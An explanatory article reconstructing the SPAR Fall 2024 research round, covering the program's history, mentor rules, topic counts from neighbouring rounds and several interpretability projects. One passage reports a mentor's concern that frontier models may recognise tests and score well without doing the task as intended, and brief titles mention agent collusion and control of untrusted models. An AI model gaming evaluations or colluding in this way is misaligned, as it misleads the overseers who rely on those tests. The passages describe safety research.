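# The mentor project list of the SPAR Fall 2024 research round

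## What is SPAR, and how did a mentor's proposal get onto its list?

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time, remote program for people who are new to research on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. An experienced researcher, the mentor, proposes a project, picks a small team and supervises it for about three months. The team members, or mentees, range from undergraduates to working professionals, and they fit the project around a degree or a job. SPAR runs in rounds named by season and year. In each round, it advertises the mentors' proposals in one list, and applicants choose from it.

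### From Berkeley to Kairos

SPAR began in spring 2023, when the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), a student group at UC Berkeley, ran a first round with 12 researchers and 38 participants. The researchers came from organizations such as the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Their projects ranged from a literature review on abstractions of computations to open-source software work for students who wanted to become research engineers (BASIS, 2023). BASIS took the name SPAR and much of its working material from a program at Stanford.

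The organizers wanted to give capable students a next step after introductory AI safety courses, which had spread widely among university groups without an equally standard follow-up. Several groups had tried running small research programs but had run short of organizers and mentors. BASIS, the Berkeley group, proposed to pool applicants and paperwork across universities and to look for more junior mentors. MATS, a better-known training program for alignment researchers, relied mostly on well-established people. BASIS thought that graduate students, and some MATS trainees, could supervise undergraduates well if they had a good idea for a project. A mentor on a later SPAR list may therefore be a doctoral student leading a team for the first time.

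Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized the fall 2023 round together, as Sett announced, and took applications in two waves because the universities' calendars differed. By the following summer the student groups had stepped back. *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* (Lauren M, 2024) invited applications for a round from 14 June to 10 September 2024 and described SPAR's organizers only as "a small team outside the university organizing ecosystem".

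SPAR then passed to Kairos, a new organization. On 25 October 2024, *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) presented Kairos as SPAR's future home. On 5 November, *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) called for Spring 2025 mentors and added that Kairos was running the program "starting this round".

Fall 2024 falls between these two announcements, and SPAR's surviving announcements give neither its dates nor its organizers' names. Kairos took over with Spring 2025, so somebody else ran Fall 2024, most likely the small team that had run the summer round. A three-month round fits between 10 September 2024, when the summer projects were due to end, and 10 February 2025, when the spring ones were due to start. Covarrubias and Topaz wrote in late October that SPAR was "now on its fifth iteration". Counting spring 2023, fall 2023, spring 2024 and summer 2024 as the first four,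 the fifth would be Fall 2024, and it would have been running as they wrote. The phrase could also mean Spring 2025, the round they were advertising, if they didn't count the Berkeley pilot.

The funding records don't settle the dates either. Open Philanthropy's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* announces a $189,350 grant to SPAR, and Good Ventures lists a $13,300 grant with the same description. Neither notice has a date that would tie the money to a round.

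The Berkeley student group that founded SPAR continued to run its own projects after SPAR left the university. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) lists five of them. This list could be mistaken for SPAR's because it covers the same season and comes from SPAR's founders, but it belongs to a separate program. In that program, the student organizers screened applications before any mentor saw them and aimed to send each applicant's forms to at most two mentors.

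### From the form to the published list

No rulebook for Fall 2024 survives, but SPAR published rules for the rounds before and after it. Where those rules agree, it is reasonable to assume they also applied in Fall 2024. The schedules for both rounds put the steps in the same order.

| Step | Summer 2024 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors' proposals due | 26 April, later 10 May | 25 November 2024 |
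| Mentee applications | 29 April to 24 May | 15 December to 8 January |
| Projects | 14 June to 10 September | 10 February to 17 May |

Mentors wrote their proposals seven weeks before anyone could start work on them under the original summer timetable, and eleven weeks before for Spring 2025. The Fall 2024 proposals were probably written in the middle of 2024.

Mentors began by filling in a form. SPAR's description of who could do so barely changed during 2024. Its summer announcement addressed graduate students, academics, full-time AI safety researchers, independent researchers and people with earlier full-time research experience, for example as fellows of MATS or of GovAI, a research center on AI governance. agucova used the same words in November, so this is the one rule that can be applied to Fall 2024 with some confidence.

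The proposal also had to be on topic. On its mentor page of spring 2024 SPAR required projects to address catastrophic risk from AI, through alignment research, governance research or safety engineering. It kept the condition about catastrophic risk in early 2025. Within that limit mentors could offer quite different kinds of work:

- Interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its answers, by examining its internal workings. One project of the first Berkeley round, on separating the features that a network represents, was of this kind.
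- An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Another Berkeley project tested how far language models "know what they don't know".
- AI governance is research on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. SPAR gave mentors two examples in early 2025: reviews of risk-assessment techniques and proposals for international coordination.
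- AI welfare is research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and what would follow if they did.

AI welfare fits least well under a rule about catastrophe. SPAR named it as within scope when describing the breadth of the Spring 2026 round in its call for mentors. A mentor could still have gotten a welfare project accepted under the older wording, depending on how strictly SPAR read the proposals.

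It is hard to establish how strictly SPAR screened project proposals for Fall 2024, because its rules changed between spring 2024 and early 2025. In spring 2024, SPAR expected to "host and promote every project proposal that is submitted" and told mentors that they did not have to go through an application process. The organizers would speak privately with any mentor whose project did not meet the guidelines. The page describing this policy also listed the Summer 2024 deadlines, so the policy covered that round too. By early 2025, the requirements depended on the mentor's background. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and technical staff at AI companies could propose any AI safety project. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars had to stay close to their existing research. Anyone else needed obvious credentials for the project, and undergraduates were accepted only as exceptions.

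The open-door rule more likely applied in Fall 2024, since it was the last one in force beforehand and the same team was probably still in charge. However, SPAR promised to "vet mentors and projects" on its early 2025 page for mentees, which still gave the contact address that the organizers had used before Kairos arrived. Some of the page's text may therefore predate the handover, and so may the vetting. Under both rules, a mentor had to be visibly qualified and the project had to be relevant to catastrophic risk. It is unclear which rule applied, but the difference matters mainly for junior mentors, who could propose something far from their own research under the open-door rule.

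SPAR published the proposals that qualified mentors sent in, without ranking them or picking the most important problems in the field. What mentors proposed depended on their interests and on what a part-time team could do in three months. A list could also be incomplete. On SPAR's spring 2024 home page, *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, the organizers warned that they might not advertise late proposals widely. They also noted that a mentor's employer was not involved in a project merely because the mentor worked there. A proposal from someone at a large AI company is that person's idea and is little evidence of the company's plans.

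### Choosing a team, or not

Once the list was public, applicants could apply to several projects on one form. In early 2025, SPAR told them to expect interviews and offers at short notice. Early in the application period, the organizers sent each mentor a table of applicants to their project, and the mentor could start interviewing straight away. SPAR helped with messages and screening if asked. Mentors chose which applicants to accept, as they had since the first round.

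In November 2024, agucova wrote that mentors could decide whether to run a project after seeing who had applied, which made proposals "zero-commitment until they accept any mentees". SPAR said on its website in early 2025 that a mentor could reject every applicant and cancel the project. Both statements concern Spring 2025, but mentors already had complete control over whom they worked with in spring 2024, so mentors could cancel a project in Fall 2024 too.

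An entry on the list is evidence that a mentor offered a project, but not that a team formed or finished the work. Some proposals may have drawn very few applicants. There are no figures for Fall 2024, but a year later, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. The program was bigger by then and has kept growing. Kairos (2026) puts SPAR at five times its size at the takeover.

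### Three months of supervision

SPAR set few requirements for projects that went ahead and left the rest to the mentor. In spring 2024 it required only one hour a week from mentors, who could leave daily management to the students. In November agucova expected mentors to spend 2 to 12 hours a week, while mentees typically worked 5 to 20. By early 2025 SPAR wanted a weekly team meeting, an individual meeting with each mentee every week or two, a chat channel and some system for tracking tasks. SPAR didn't pay mentors or mentees a salary, though some projects received money for computing.

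One mentor, for example, took part in the two rounds before Fall 2024. The mentor had a research idea about language models and a prototype of the experiment built in a weekend, and spent a few hours writing the project plan and the application. Applicants' names appeared in the table, interviews and offers followed, and four capable mentees joined. The process went very smoothly up to that point.

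Dividing the work was the hard part. The mentor at first wanted the team to finish one experiment before starting the next, fearing that they would otherwise reach the deadline with three nearly finished experiments and no usable results. But the mentees worked few hours and had little contact with one another, so this plan wasted most of their time. The mentor gave up on it and let them work in parallel, but then the team had to wait for the mentor to settle questions of experimental design. The models' measured behavior also shifted with small changes in prompt wording, a problem that nobody had planned for and that took up much of the engineering effort.

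The mentor's one complaint about SPAR itself was that it made changing plans difficult. The project had a three-month plan on file, a fixed deadline and four people whose work ought to appear in the final write-up, so it was awkward to drop a line of research that had stopped looking useful. The mentor guessed that more freedom would have made the research slightly better, but still thought the constraints were worthwhile, because SPAR has to judge plans in advance and protect mentees from having their work thrown away. In the summer round, the same mentor gave each mentee an independent line of research from the first day, and the project ran noticeably better.

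This is a single case from before Fall 2024, reported by someone who liked the program. But the pressure came from the program's format, which did not change much over the year. If other mentors felt the same pressure, the projects that went ahead probably stayed fairly close to their published descriptions, perhaps too close.

Spring 2024 teams had a midterm report due on 12 April and a final report due on 31 May, with feedback forms after each and a poster session tentatively planned for 1 June. SPAR's early 2025 home page, *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship*, listed both reports as mandatory and the poster session as optional. Fall 2024 teams very probably had to submit the same two reports. These reports went to the organizers, so a team could meet every requirement without publishing a paper, dataset or forum post. The lack of a public output is therefore only weak evidence that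 a project failed or never began.

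## Who offered projects in Fall 2024, and how were the topics divided?

There is no known copy of SPAR's Fall 2024 project list, and no known mentor's page, CV, forum post or paper names a project from that round. The mentors, their affiliations and the balance of topics are therefore unknown. Records may well exist, most likely in CVs and paper acknowledgements, which are hard to search. Much more is documented about the rounds just before and after. Those rounds give a rough idea of what SPAR mentors were offering at the time, but they don't show which projects were offered in Fall 2024.

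### Tying a paper to a round

The safest evidence of which round a project belonged to is a statement by the team, the mentor or SPAR that gives the season and year. For example, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) says in its acknowledgements that the research was done "as part of SPAR Fall 2025", that SPAR provided funding and recruiting infrastructure, and that the project would not have existed otherwise. If a team thanks SPAR without naming a season, we know that the project went through the program but not when.

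Matching this paper to a project list by date and subject would have put it in Spring 2026, which is the wrong round. It came out in May 2026, the month the Spring 2026 projects ended, and that round's list included a project that seems to match. Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind offered to study "complementarity", the amount by which a human and an AI working together do better than either alone, at spotting harmful conversations. A Fall 2024 team that took as long to publish would have done so in the spring or summer of 2025, alongside the next round's teams.

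A mentor's name isn't enough to identify a paper's round either, because some mentors return. Gabriel Kulp supervised a project on GPU side channels in Spring 2025 and offered another in Spring 2026. (GPUs are the chips that run most AI systems, and a side channel is information leaked by a chip's physical behavior, such as its power use.) Aaron Scher, Rohan Subramani, Yuxiao Li and Andy Arditi were also mentors in both rounds. So was Diogo Cruz, who described one of the Spring 2026 projects as a continuation of earlier work with different mentees. A paper from continuing research like this could belong to either round, or partly to both.

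Ariana Azarbal, Xavier Poncini and Juan Vazquez were mentees in Spring 2025 and mentors a year later, so a CV that mentions "SPAR" without a season or role could mean the person was a mentee or a mentor.

SPAR's own attributions need checking. On its page for the Spring 2025 Demo Day, an online event on 11 May 2025 where teams presented their work, SPAR (2025) credited that round's projects with acceptances at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. NeurIPS selects its papers in the autumn and the Spring 2025 teams started in February, so any NeurIPS paper accepted by May must have come from work that began before the round. SPAR may have counted a project a mentor had carried over, or credited the wrong round. When it advertised the next Demo Day, SPAR attributed such acceptances to "previous SPAR rounds" without naming them. One of those papers could have come from Fall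 2024, but this can't be checked from either notice because neither gives the papers' titles.

### How many projects the other rounds had

SPAR published project numbers for several rounds, although it did not always count the same thing.

| Round | Projects offered | Projects presented at Demo Day |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023, first wave | 18 | no figure found |
| Fall 2024 | unknown | unknown |
| Spring 2025 | 46 | 43 |
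| Fall 2025 | more than 80 | more than 90 |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | no figure found |

SPAR gave the Fall 2023 figure while recruiting advisors for a second wave, so the full total was presumably higher. For Summer 2024, the round just before Fall 2024, SPAR listed technical and governance projects separately, but its announcement gave no totals.

The first usable figure after the gap is from Spring 2025, when SPAR offered 46 projects. Fall 2024 may well have been about that size or somewhat smaller, since the program grew in each later round with figures. But Spring 2025 was the first round under Kairos, and a new organization making its own call for mentors could have changed the number abruptly.

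Mentors could cancel projects, so there would probably be fewer at Demo Day than on the list. In Spring 2025 there were only three fewer, so most of the proposals on that list seem to have found a team that lasted until May. If Fall 2024 was similar, its list would be a fair guide to the work people did.

The count rose in Fall 2025, from more than 80 projects when SPAR opened applications to more than 90 in its December advertisement for Demo Day. The list probably grew after the announcement. Spring 2026 had 137 projects, and SPAR later described that round as about 50 percent larger than Fall 2025, which implies about 91 projects in Fall 2025. Some mentors may also have split one proposal into several projects. Subtracting one column from the other therefore doesn't give the number of cancellations, and even the small drop in Spring 2025 could reflect both cancellations and late additions.

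### Topics in the round that followed

The Spring 2025 Demo Day page is the closest thing to a topic list for the period. It lists each project's title, mentors and mentees, but no descriptions or topic labels, so the sorting below is based on titles alone. Each project counts once, and a project whose title fits two topics goes under the kind of work the title describes. For example, a project that uses interpretability to detect anomalies counts as interpretability.

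| Topic, Spring 2025 projects presented | Projects | Mentee places |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 16 | 52 |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 7 | 23 |
| Governance, economics and strategy | 4 | 29 |
| Security of AI hardware | 3 | 10 |
| Other alignment work, including training methods and theory | 13 | 64 |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 178 |

Several of these placements are debatable. Lucas Hansen's "Concrete Demos of AI Risks" and Simon Lermen's "Dangers of language model agents" are under other alignment work but could count as evaluations. The hardware projects could count as governance, because governments checking compliance with an AI agreement need to know whether they can trust the chips. Interpretability remains the largest subject under any of these choices, with at least twice as many projects as governance.

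Governance looks considerably bigger when measured by number of people. Deric Cheng and Justin Bullock supervised 17 mentees on a survey of the economic risks of transformative AI, which is AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They supervised another five on "soft nationalization", a study of US policy on government control of AI companies. Joe O'Brien's team of four worked on funding priorities for AI safety and governance, and Scher's team of three reviewed frontier AI development in China. Policy research can take large teams because people can divide a survey by chapter or by country. Counting projects on the missing Fall 2024 list would have the same weakness, because a team of 17 would count the same as a team of one.

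The biggest team had 24 mentees and worked with Jonas Hallgren and Aaron Halpern on value alignment in "collective intelligence systems". It accounted for more than a third of the mentee places in the category of other alignment work. Half of the teams had three mentees or fewer, and six had only one.

The seven evaluation projects covered different topics. Andy Liu's five mentees built a benchmark for collusion between AI agents that bargain with each other. Cruz's team worked on a robust way to test unlearning, which is the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. One of Samuel Brown's two projects automatically generated test scenarios to find the tendencies and failure modes of AI agents. The other, with Bruno Mlodozeniec, used chess-style ratings to rank models on challenges they set for one another. Ole Jorgensen's four mentees ran experiments meant to help people who evaluate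 language models. The remaining two projects dealt with hidden reasoning and with the control of untrusted models.

The Spring 2025 page lists 41 mentors for 43 projects. Stefan Heimersheim had three projects, and a few others had two. SPAR did not list affiliations, so it is unclear from the page how many mentors were doctoral students and how many worked at AI companies or research institutes. Mentors often return, so some of these people may also have been mentors in Fall 2024, but being on the Spring 2025 page is no evidence that any particular person was.

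### The growth of governance

The mix of topics changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026, so the timing of the Fall 2024 round matters. In the first wave of Fall 2023, most projects were alignment research, and the organizers asked for more governance and engineering projects in the second. By Summer 2024, governance had its own list, which suggests there were enough governance projects to list separately. In Spring 2025, only four of the 43 presented projects were clearly about governance, economics or strategy.

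The large increase in policy projects came later. SPAR offered more than 30 in Fall 2025 and told applicants that it had "substantially increased" their share. For Spring 2026 it counted about 45 projects on policy and governance and 18 on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the steps of a network's computation. Interpretability had grown from 16 projects to 18 while the whole program roughly tripled.

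SPAR's method of counting makes this contrast a little uncertain. SPAR (2026) gave each Spring 2026 project up to five topic labels, and the topic totals in its announcement add up to about 166 for 137 projects, so one project can count under several topics. This inflates the governance figure relative to the Spring 2025 sorting, which counts each project once. But it would also inflate the interpretability figure, which hardly changed.

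Fall 2024 came before the increase. Its list probably leaned toward technical work, as the Fall 2023 and Spring 2025 lists did. This inference from those two rounds could be wrong, because a few ambitious governance mentors could change the balance in a single round.

### What a proposal looked like

The Spring 2026 list includes short descriptions, so it shows what mentors meant by an evaluation, governance or welfare project in more detail than the 2025 titles do. AI systems improved a great deal in the more than one year between Fall 2024 and that list, so its research questions are a poor guide to what mentors asked in 2024. The form of its proposals is a better guide, because the three-month format stayed the same.

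An evaluation proposal usually named an ability and a way to measure it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT proposed a benchmark for how well models infer what a user wants during a long conversation. The team would compare models with people at identifying likely intentions, noticing when those intentions change, and choosing suitable actions. Lydia Nottingham, of the University of Oxford and CBAI, asked whether a model that reads the source code of a test scenario can predict its own behavior in that scenario. Mentees could check each prediction by running the scenario, so the project suits a small part-time team.

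Two other mentors had doubts about evaluations themselves. Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that tests of the most advanced models were unreliable because the models may recognize that they are being tested, and may get high scores without doing the task as intended. Aranguri's project would study both problems and look for better tests. Jack Morris, head of research at Engram, proposed to let models write without any prompt, or invent their own tests, to find behavior that standard evaluations miss.

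Governance proposals relied more on reading and comparison. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, planned to compare the major AI companies' safety frameworks and document where their thresholds for unacceptable risk agree and differ. Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio proposed studying three to five existing systems of regulation, such as the controls on explosives and on the ingredients of illegal drugs, to judge whether screening orders for synthetic DNA is likely to work. Both mentors set the sources or the number of cases in advance, which keeps the work small enough for three months.

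Scher, by then listed under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered three connected projects on how countries could verify an international agreement on AI. One would work out how to monitor chip production during a halt in AI development. Another would test the common assumption that today's chips are too insecure to use for verification, and examine whether cheap additions such as video cameras could make them good enough. The third would study limits on the bandwidth between a group of chips and the outside world. Such policy projects need mentees who understand hardware, so the line between governance and technical work is less clear than SPAR's two Summer 2024 lists implied.

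SPAR counted six AI welfare projects in Spring 2026. Arvo Muñoz Moran of the research organization Rethink Priorities offered the most mathematical of those described here. Researchers there had built a Bayesian hierarchical model, a multi-layered statistical model that uses expert evidence to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious. Mentees would try other versions of the model and change its assumptions one by one to see how much the estimate changes. A large change would mean that the estimate depends more on the modelers' choices than on the evidence.

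Jeff Sebo of New York University was a mentor on two more projects. Sebo, Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI and Toni Sims proposed a paper on whether AI systems should have economic rights. It would look at past and present systems with some control over money, set out the arguments for and against such rights, and suggest rules. Sebo, Sims, Diana Mocanu and Visa Kurki proposed a report on how an AI system could become a legal person and which routes are likely to cause political disputes first. SPAR also labeled both projects as national policy, so each could count as governance too.

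Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong and Peter Salib of the University of Houston offered an experimental project on testing and training AI agents to respond to incentives. SPAR put it under welfare, alignment and behavioral evaluation.

It is unclear when AI welfare projects first appeared on a SPAR list. In its Spring 2026 announcement, SPAR marked biosecurity as new that round but did not mark AI welfare, so welfare projects may have appeared in Fall 2025 or earlier. None of the 43 titles at the Spring 2025 Demo Day mentions AI welfare. A welfare proposal in Fall 2024 would have been early, and probably the only one on the list.

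## What did the interpretability mentors propose, and what came of it?

No interpretability project is on record for Fall 2024. The nearest evidence is a Summer 2024 project, an undated SPAR project that might belong to Fall 2024, and the Spring 2025 interpretability projects. Mentors applied for Spring 2025 by late November 2024, probably while the Fall 2024 teams were working, so the Spring 2025 projects show what interested SPAR mentors that autumn. The research questions of most of these later projects are known only from their titles.

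### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers want to read a network's internal state as a list of concepts. Individual neurons don't provide one, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the state as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable concept. In the NeurIPS talk *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) called the technique "a big focus" of recent work and promised to assess its biggest problems.

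*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual formulas. An encoder turns the state $h$ into feature activations $c$, and a decoder uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}^T c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$$

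The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by α, so it grows when more features are used or when they are used more strongly.

Suppose the state is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, though a real one has far more features than the state has numbers. Feature A points along (1, 0), feature B along (0, 1) and feature C along (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct the state exactly with 3 units of A and 4 of B, for a penalty of 0.7 when α is 0.1. It could also reconstruct it exactly with 5 units of C alone, for a penalty of 0.5, so training favors C. Training would even favor setting C slightly too low, giving up a little accuracy to lower the penalty. At 4.95 units, the error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. A low loss doesn't prove that the original model treats C as a concept.

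The Summer 2024 project used these features to study how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer. In *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, bensenberner, danibalcells and colleagues (2024) looked for related features using only statistical correlations. Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, supervised the work. They wanted to estimate, with little computation, how many features are new in a layer and how many it passes on from earlier layers. They found communities of related features, and some features that looked roughly like logical combinations of earlier ones, such as a feature that is active when two earlier ones both are. Correlation can't show that the earlier features cause the later one, so these relationships are candidates for further testing. The post came out on 7 November 2024, but its first line identifies it as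 work from the summer round.

Another SPAR team tried to explain the predictions of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, completely in terms of such features. The team did not say which round it was in, but it used an algorithm that was new in 2024, so the work could be from Fall 2024 or either of the two rounds before it.

The algorithm first multiplies each feature's activation by the derivative of the model's loss with respect to that activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the derivative is −0.3, the feature lowered the loss by roughly 0.6. The algorithm keeps the features with the largest effects at each stage of the model, then estimates how strongly each one influences later ones. It has to subtract indirect effects, because if feature A affects C partly through B, counting the whole effect as a direct link from A to C would count part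 of it twice.

The team reasoned that at least the last feature before the output should explain the model's prediction, and it did for two of the five prompts they tried. After "Copyright (C", the model gave the closing parenthesis a probability of 82 percent, and the most important feature did promote closing parentheses. After "Make America Great", the model gave "Again" a probability of 95 percent, but the most important feature promoted capitalized transition words in general. Even in the two successful cases, the features further back either had no clear meaning or promoted casual exclamations.

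The team had set out to find either a full explanation or a failure, and it reported a failure, concluding that autoencoders trained separately on each part of a model can't be chained into a full explanation. Five prompts on one small model are not much evidence, though, and the team could still find informative individual features. Anthropic later used a related tool that spans several layers at once to explain how its model Claude adds two-digit numbers. That answers the team's broader question for at least one behavior, though not with the method the team tested.

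Other research also gave reasons for doubt. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a forum post, cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. If the features were the model's own building blocks, repeated training should recover the same ones. The post also cites 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on a chat model using ordinary pretraining text. Those autoencoders did not find the direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to refusing a request. The choice of text may explain this, but refusal is the kind of behavior a safety researcher would want to find. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark from the MATS training program, gave researchers a more systematic way to look for such failures.

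SPAR mentors were still working with sparse autoencoders in Spring 2025, when two project titles mentioned them. Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath supervised three mentees on using them to understand neural networks. Yuxiao Li and six mentees explored combining them with variational autoencoders, which represent each input as a range of likely values instead of a single point. Li's project was an attempt to improve the technique, since its subtitle described separating "structured features". Other teams may have used sparse autoencoders without saying so in the title.

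### Probes and steering

Walter Laurito and four mentees worked on probing, a more direct way to look for a concept. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. SPAR's title for the project covers both supervised and unsupervised probes. A supervised probe learns its weights from labeled examples, such as statements marked true or false. An unsupervised probe uses no labels. It can be found, for instance, by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite outputs. Unsupervised probes would be useful for safety if a model learned things that its human supervisors couldn't check, because nobody could then supply the labels.

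The basic measure of a probe is its accuracy on examples it has not seen. High accuracy on one dataset isn't enough, because the probe may have learned something other than the intended property. For example, if most of the true statements in the data are short, a probe for truth could be detecting length. A convincing probe would stay accurate on different kinds of text and beat a simple baseline.

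Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the model, and the model may not use it. One way to check is activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal state as it runs and see whether its behavior changes. A simple way to get the vector is to subtract the average state for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Steering succeeds if it changes the intended behavior on most inputs and leaves the rest of the output intact.

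Steering often falls short of that. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis from Tübingen, describes steering as effective on average, with effects that vary in size. When researchers compared steering methods on a common benchmark in 2025, only their own new method could compete with prompting or retraining the model. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simply subtracting averages. This is probably the most practical objection to sparse autoencoders, since a user who wants to change a model's behavior can get better results with less work.

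### Does a language model need layer normalization?

The best-documented Spring 2025 interpretability project is Heimersheim's "Do LLMs need LayerNorm?", with the mentees Luca Baroni and Galvin Khara. Almost all large language models repeat layer normalization many times, and developers introduced it to keep training stable. It subtracts the average from each number in a list and divides the results by the list's standard deviation, or spread, so (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1).

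Normalization makes models harder to interpret. Each component of a model adds something to a shared internal state, and researchers would like to measure each contribution separately. But every contribution also changes the spread of the state's values, which changes how the model scales all the others. Researchers usually treat the spread as fixed.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made this simplification true by replacing the spread with a constant, its average value, and continuing to train the model so that it could adapt. Replacing every normalization step at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they replaced one at a time, training until the loss settled before replacing the next. They also penalized large differences in spread between positions in the text, which made training smoother.

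They did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. As a control, they gave copies of the same models equal training but left normalization in. The table shows how much worse each altered model was at predicting text than the original or the control, whichever was better.

| Model | Extra training steps | Added loss, OpenWebText | Added loss, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
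| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

OpenWebText and the Pile are large collections of text. An added loss of 0.1 means the model typically gives the correct next word or word fragment about 10 percent less probability, and 0.025 means about 2.5 percent less. Longer training did not close the gap, so normalization seems to provide a small, lasting benefit.

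On the full, unfiltered Pile, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, and Baroni and colleagues traced the difference in averages to a tiny share of texts on which the altered model seems to be wildly overconfident. Filtering hides this problem by removing texts with characters that never appear in OpenWebText. Most users of the model would never notice the problem, but a safety researcher using it as a stand-in for the original might, since rare and strange inputs are often the interesting ones.

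The gain for interpretability was mixed. Direct logit attribution is a shortcut for estimating how far one component pushes the model toward a particular next word. Its average error was 49 percent of the true effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero in the altered model. The zero follows mathematically, because the shortcut's only approximation was to treat the spread as fixed. The 49 percent is more informative because it measures how far off a common method had been. Attribution patching, a shortcut for estimating what happens when researchers swap one internal state for another, did not become noticeably more accurate, although researchers had expected it to. Normalization was therefore probably not the main source of its errors.

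The answer to the project's question is therefore no, at least for GPT-2 models that have finished their normal training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, although the extra training needed grew more slowly than the size of the model. Baroni and colleagues expected training without normalization from the start to work only for small models.

SPAR can take credit for only part of this. Its Demo Day page lists Baroni and Khara as the project's only mentees, but the paper has two more equal first authors, Joachim Schaeffer and Marat Subkhankulov. Heimersheim had also presented an earlier version, "You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning", at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. The team had to extend and test a method that already worked on one model, which is a realistic goal for three months of part-time work.

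### Toy models

Heimersheim's other two projects used toy models, which are networks small enough to study in full. One, with the mentee Sara Molas Medina, was about computation in superposition. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which may explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. Computation in superposition would mean that the network also calculates more functions than it has neurons. If real models do this, researchers can't understand them one neuron at a time.

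Judging by the mentor, the mentee and the subject, the project probably led to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026), which also went to a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Compressed computation is a toy model that had looked like a good example of computation in superposition. The team concluded that it probably wasn't one. A simpler baseline reproduced the general shape of the trained model's loss curve but did not reach as low a loss, so it does not explain everything the trained model does.

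A follow-up, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), reached the opposite conclusion after changing the loss, which is how training scores errors. It raises each error to the fourth power instead of squaring it, as is usual. With squaring, one error of 2 counts the same as four errors of 1, but with the fourth power it counts four times as much. The new loss therefore penalizes a network more for computing some functions well and neglecting others than for computing all of them moderately well, and that may be what pushes it into superposition. The tentative answer for toy models is that whether they compute in superposition depends on the loss. Language models are normally trained with a different loss from either of these, so neither paper settles what they do.

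The remaining project, with four mentees, was an "attempt to fully sparsify a toy LLM". OpenAI researchers have since done something similar in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models in which the vast majority of the weights are zero, leaving few connections to trace, and reported much simpler circuits that people can understand down to the lowest level. They also argued that explanations built from sparse autoencoder features and similar tools may partly reflect the tool instead of the model. OpenAI's result shows that the SPAR team's idea was sound if the team meant to make the weights sparse. If it meant the activations, the result is still encouraging, but it isn't a test of that idea.
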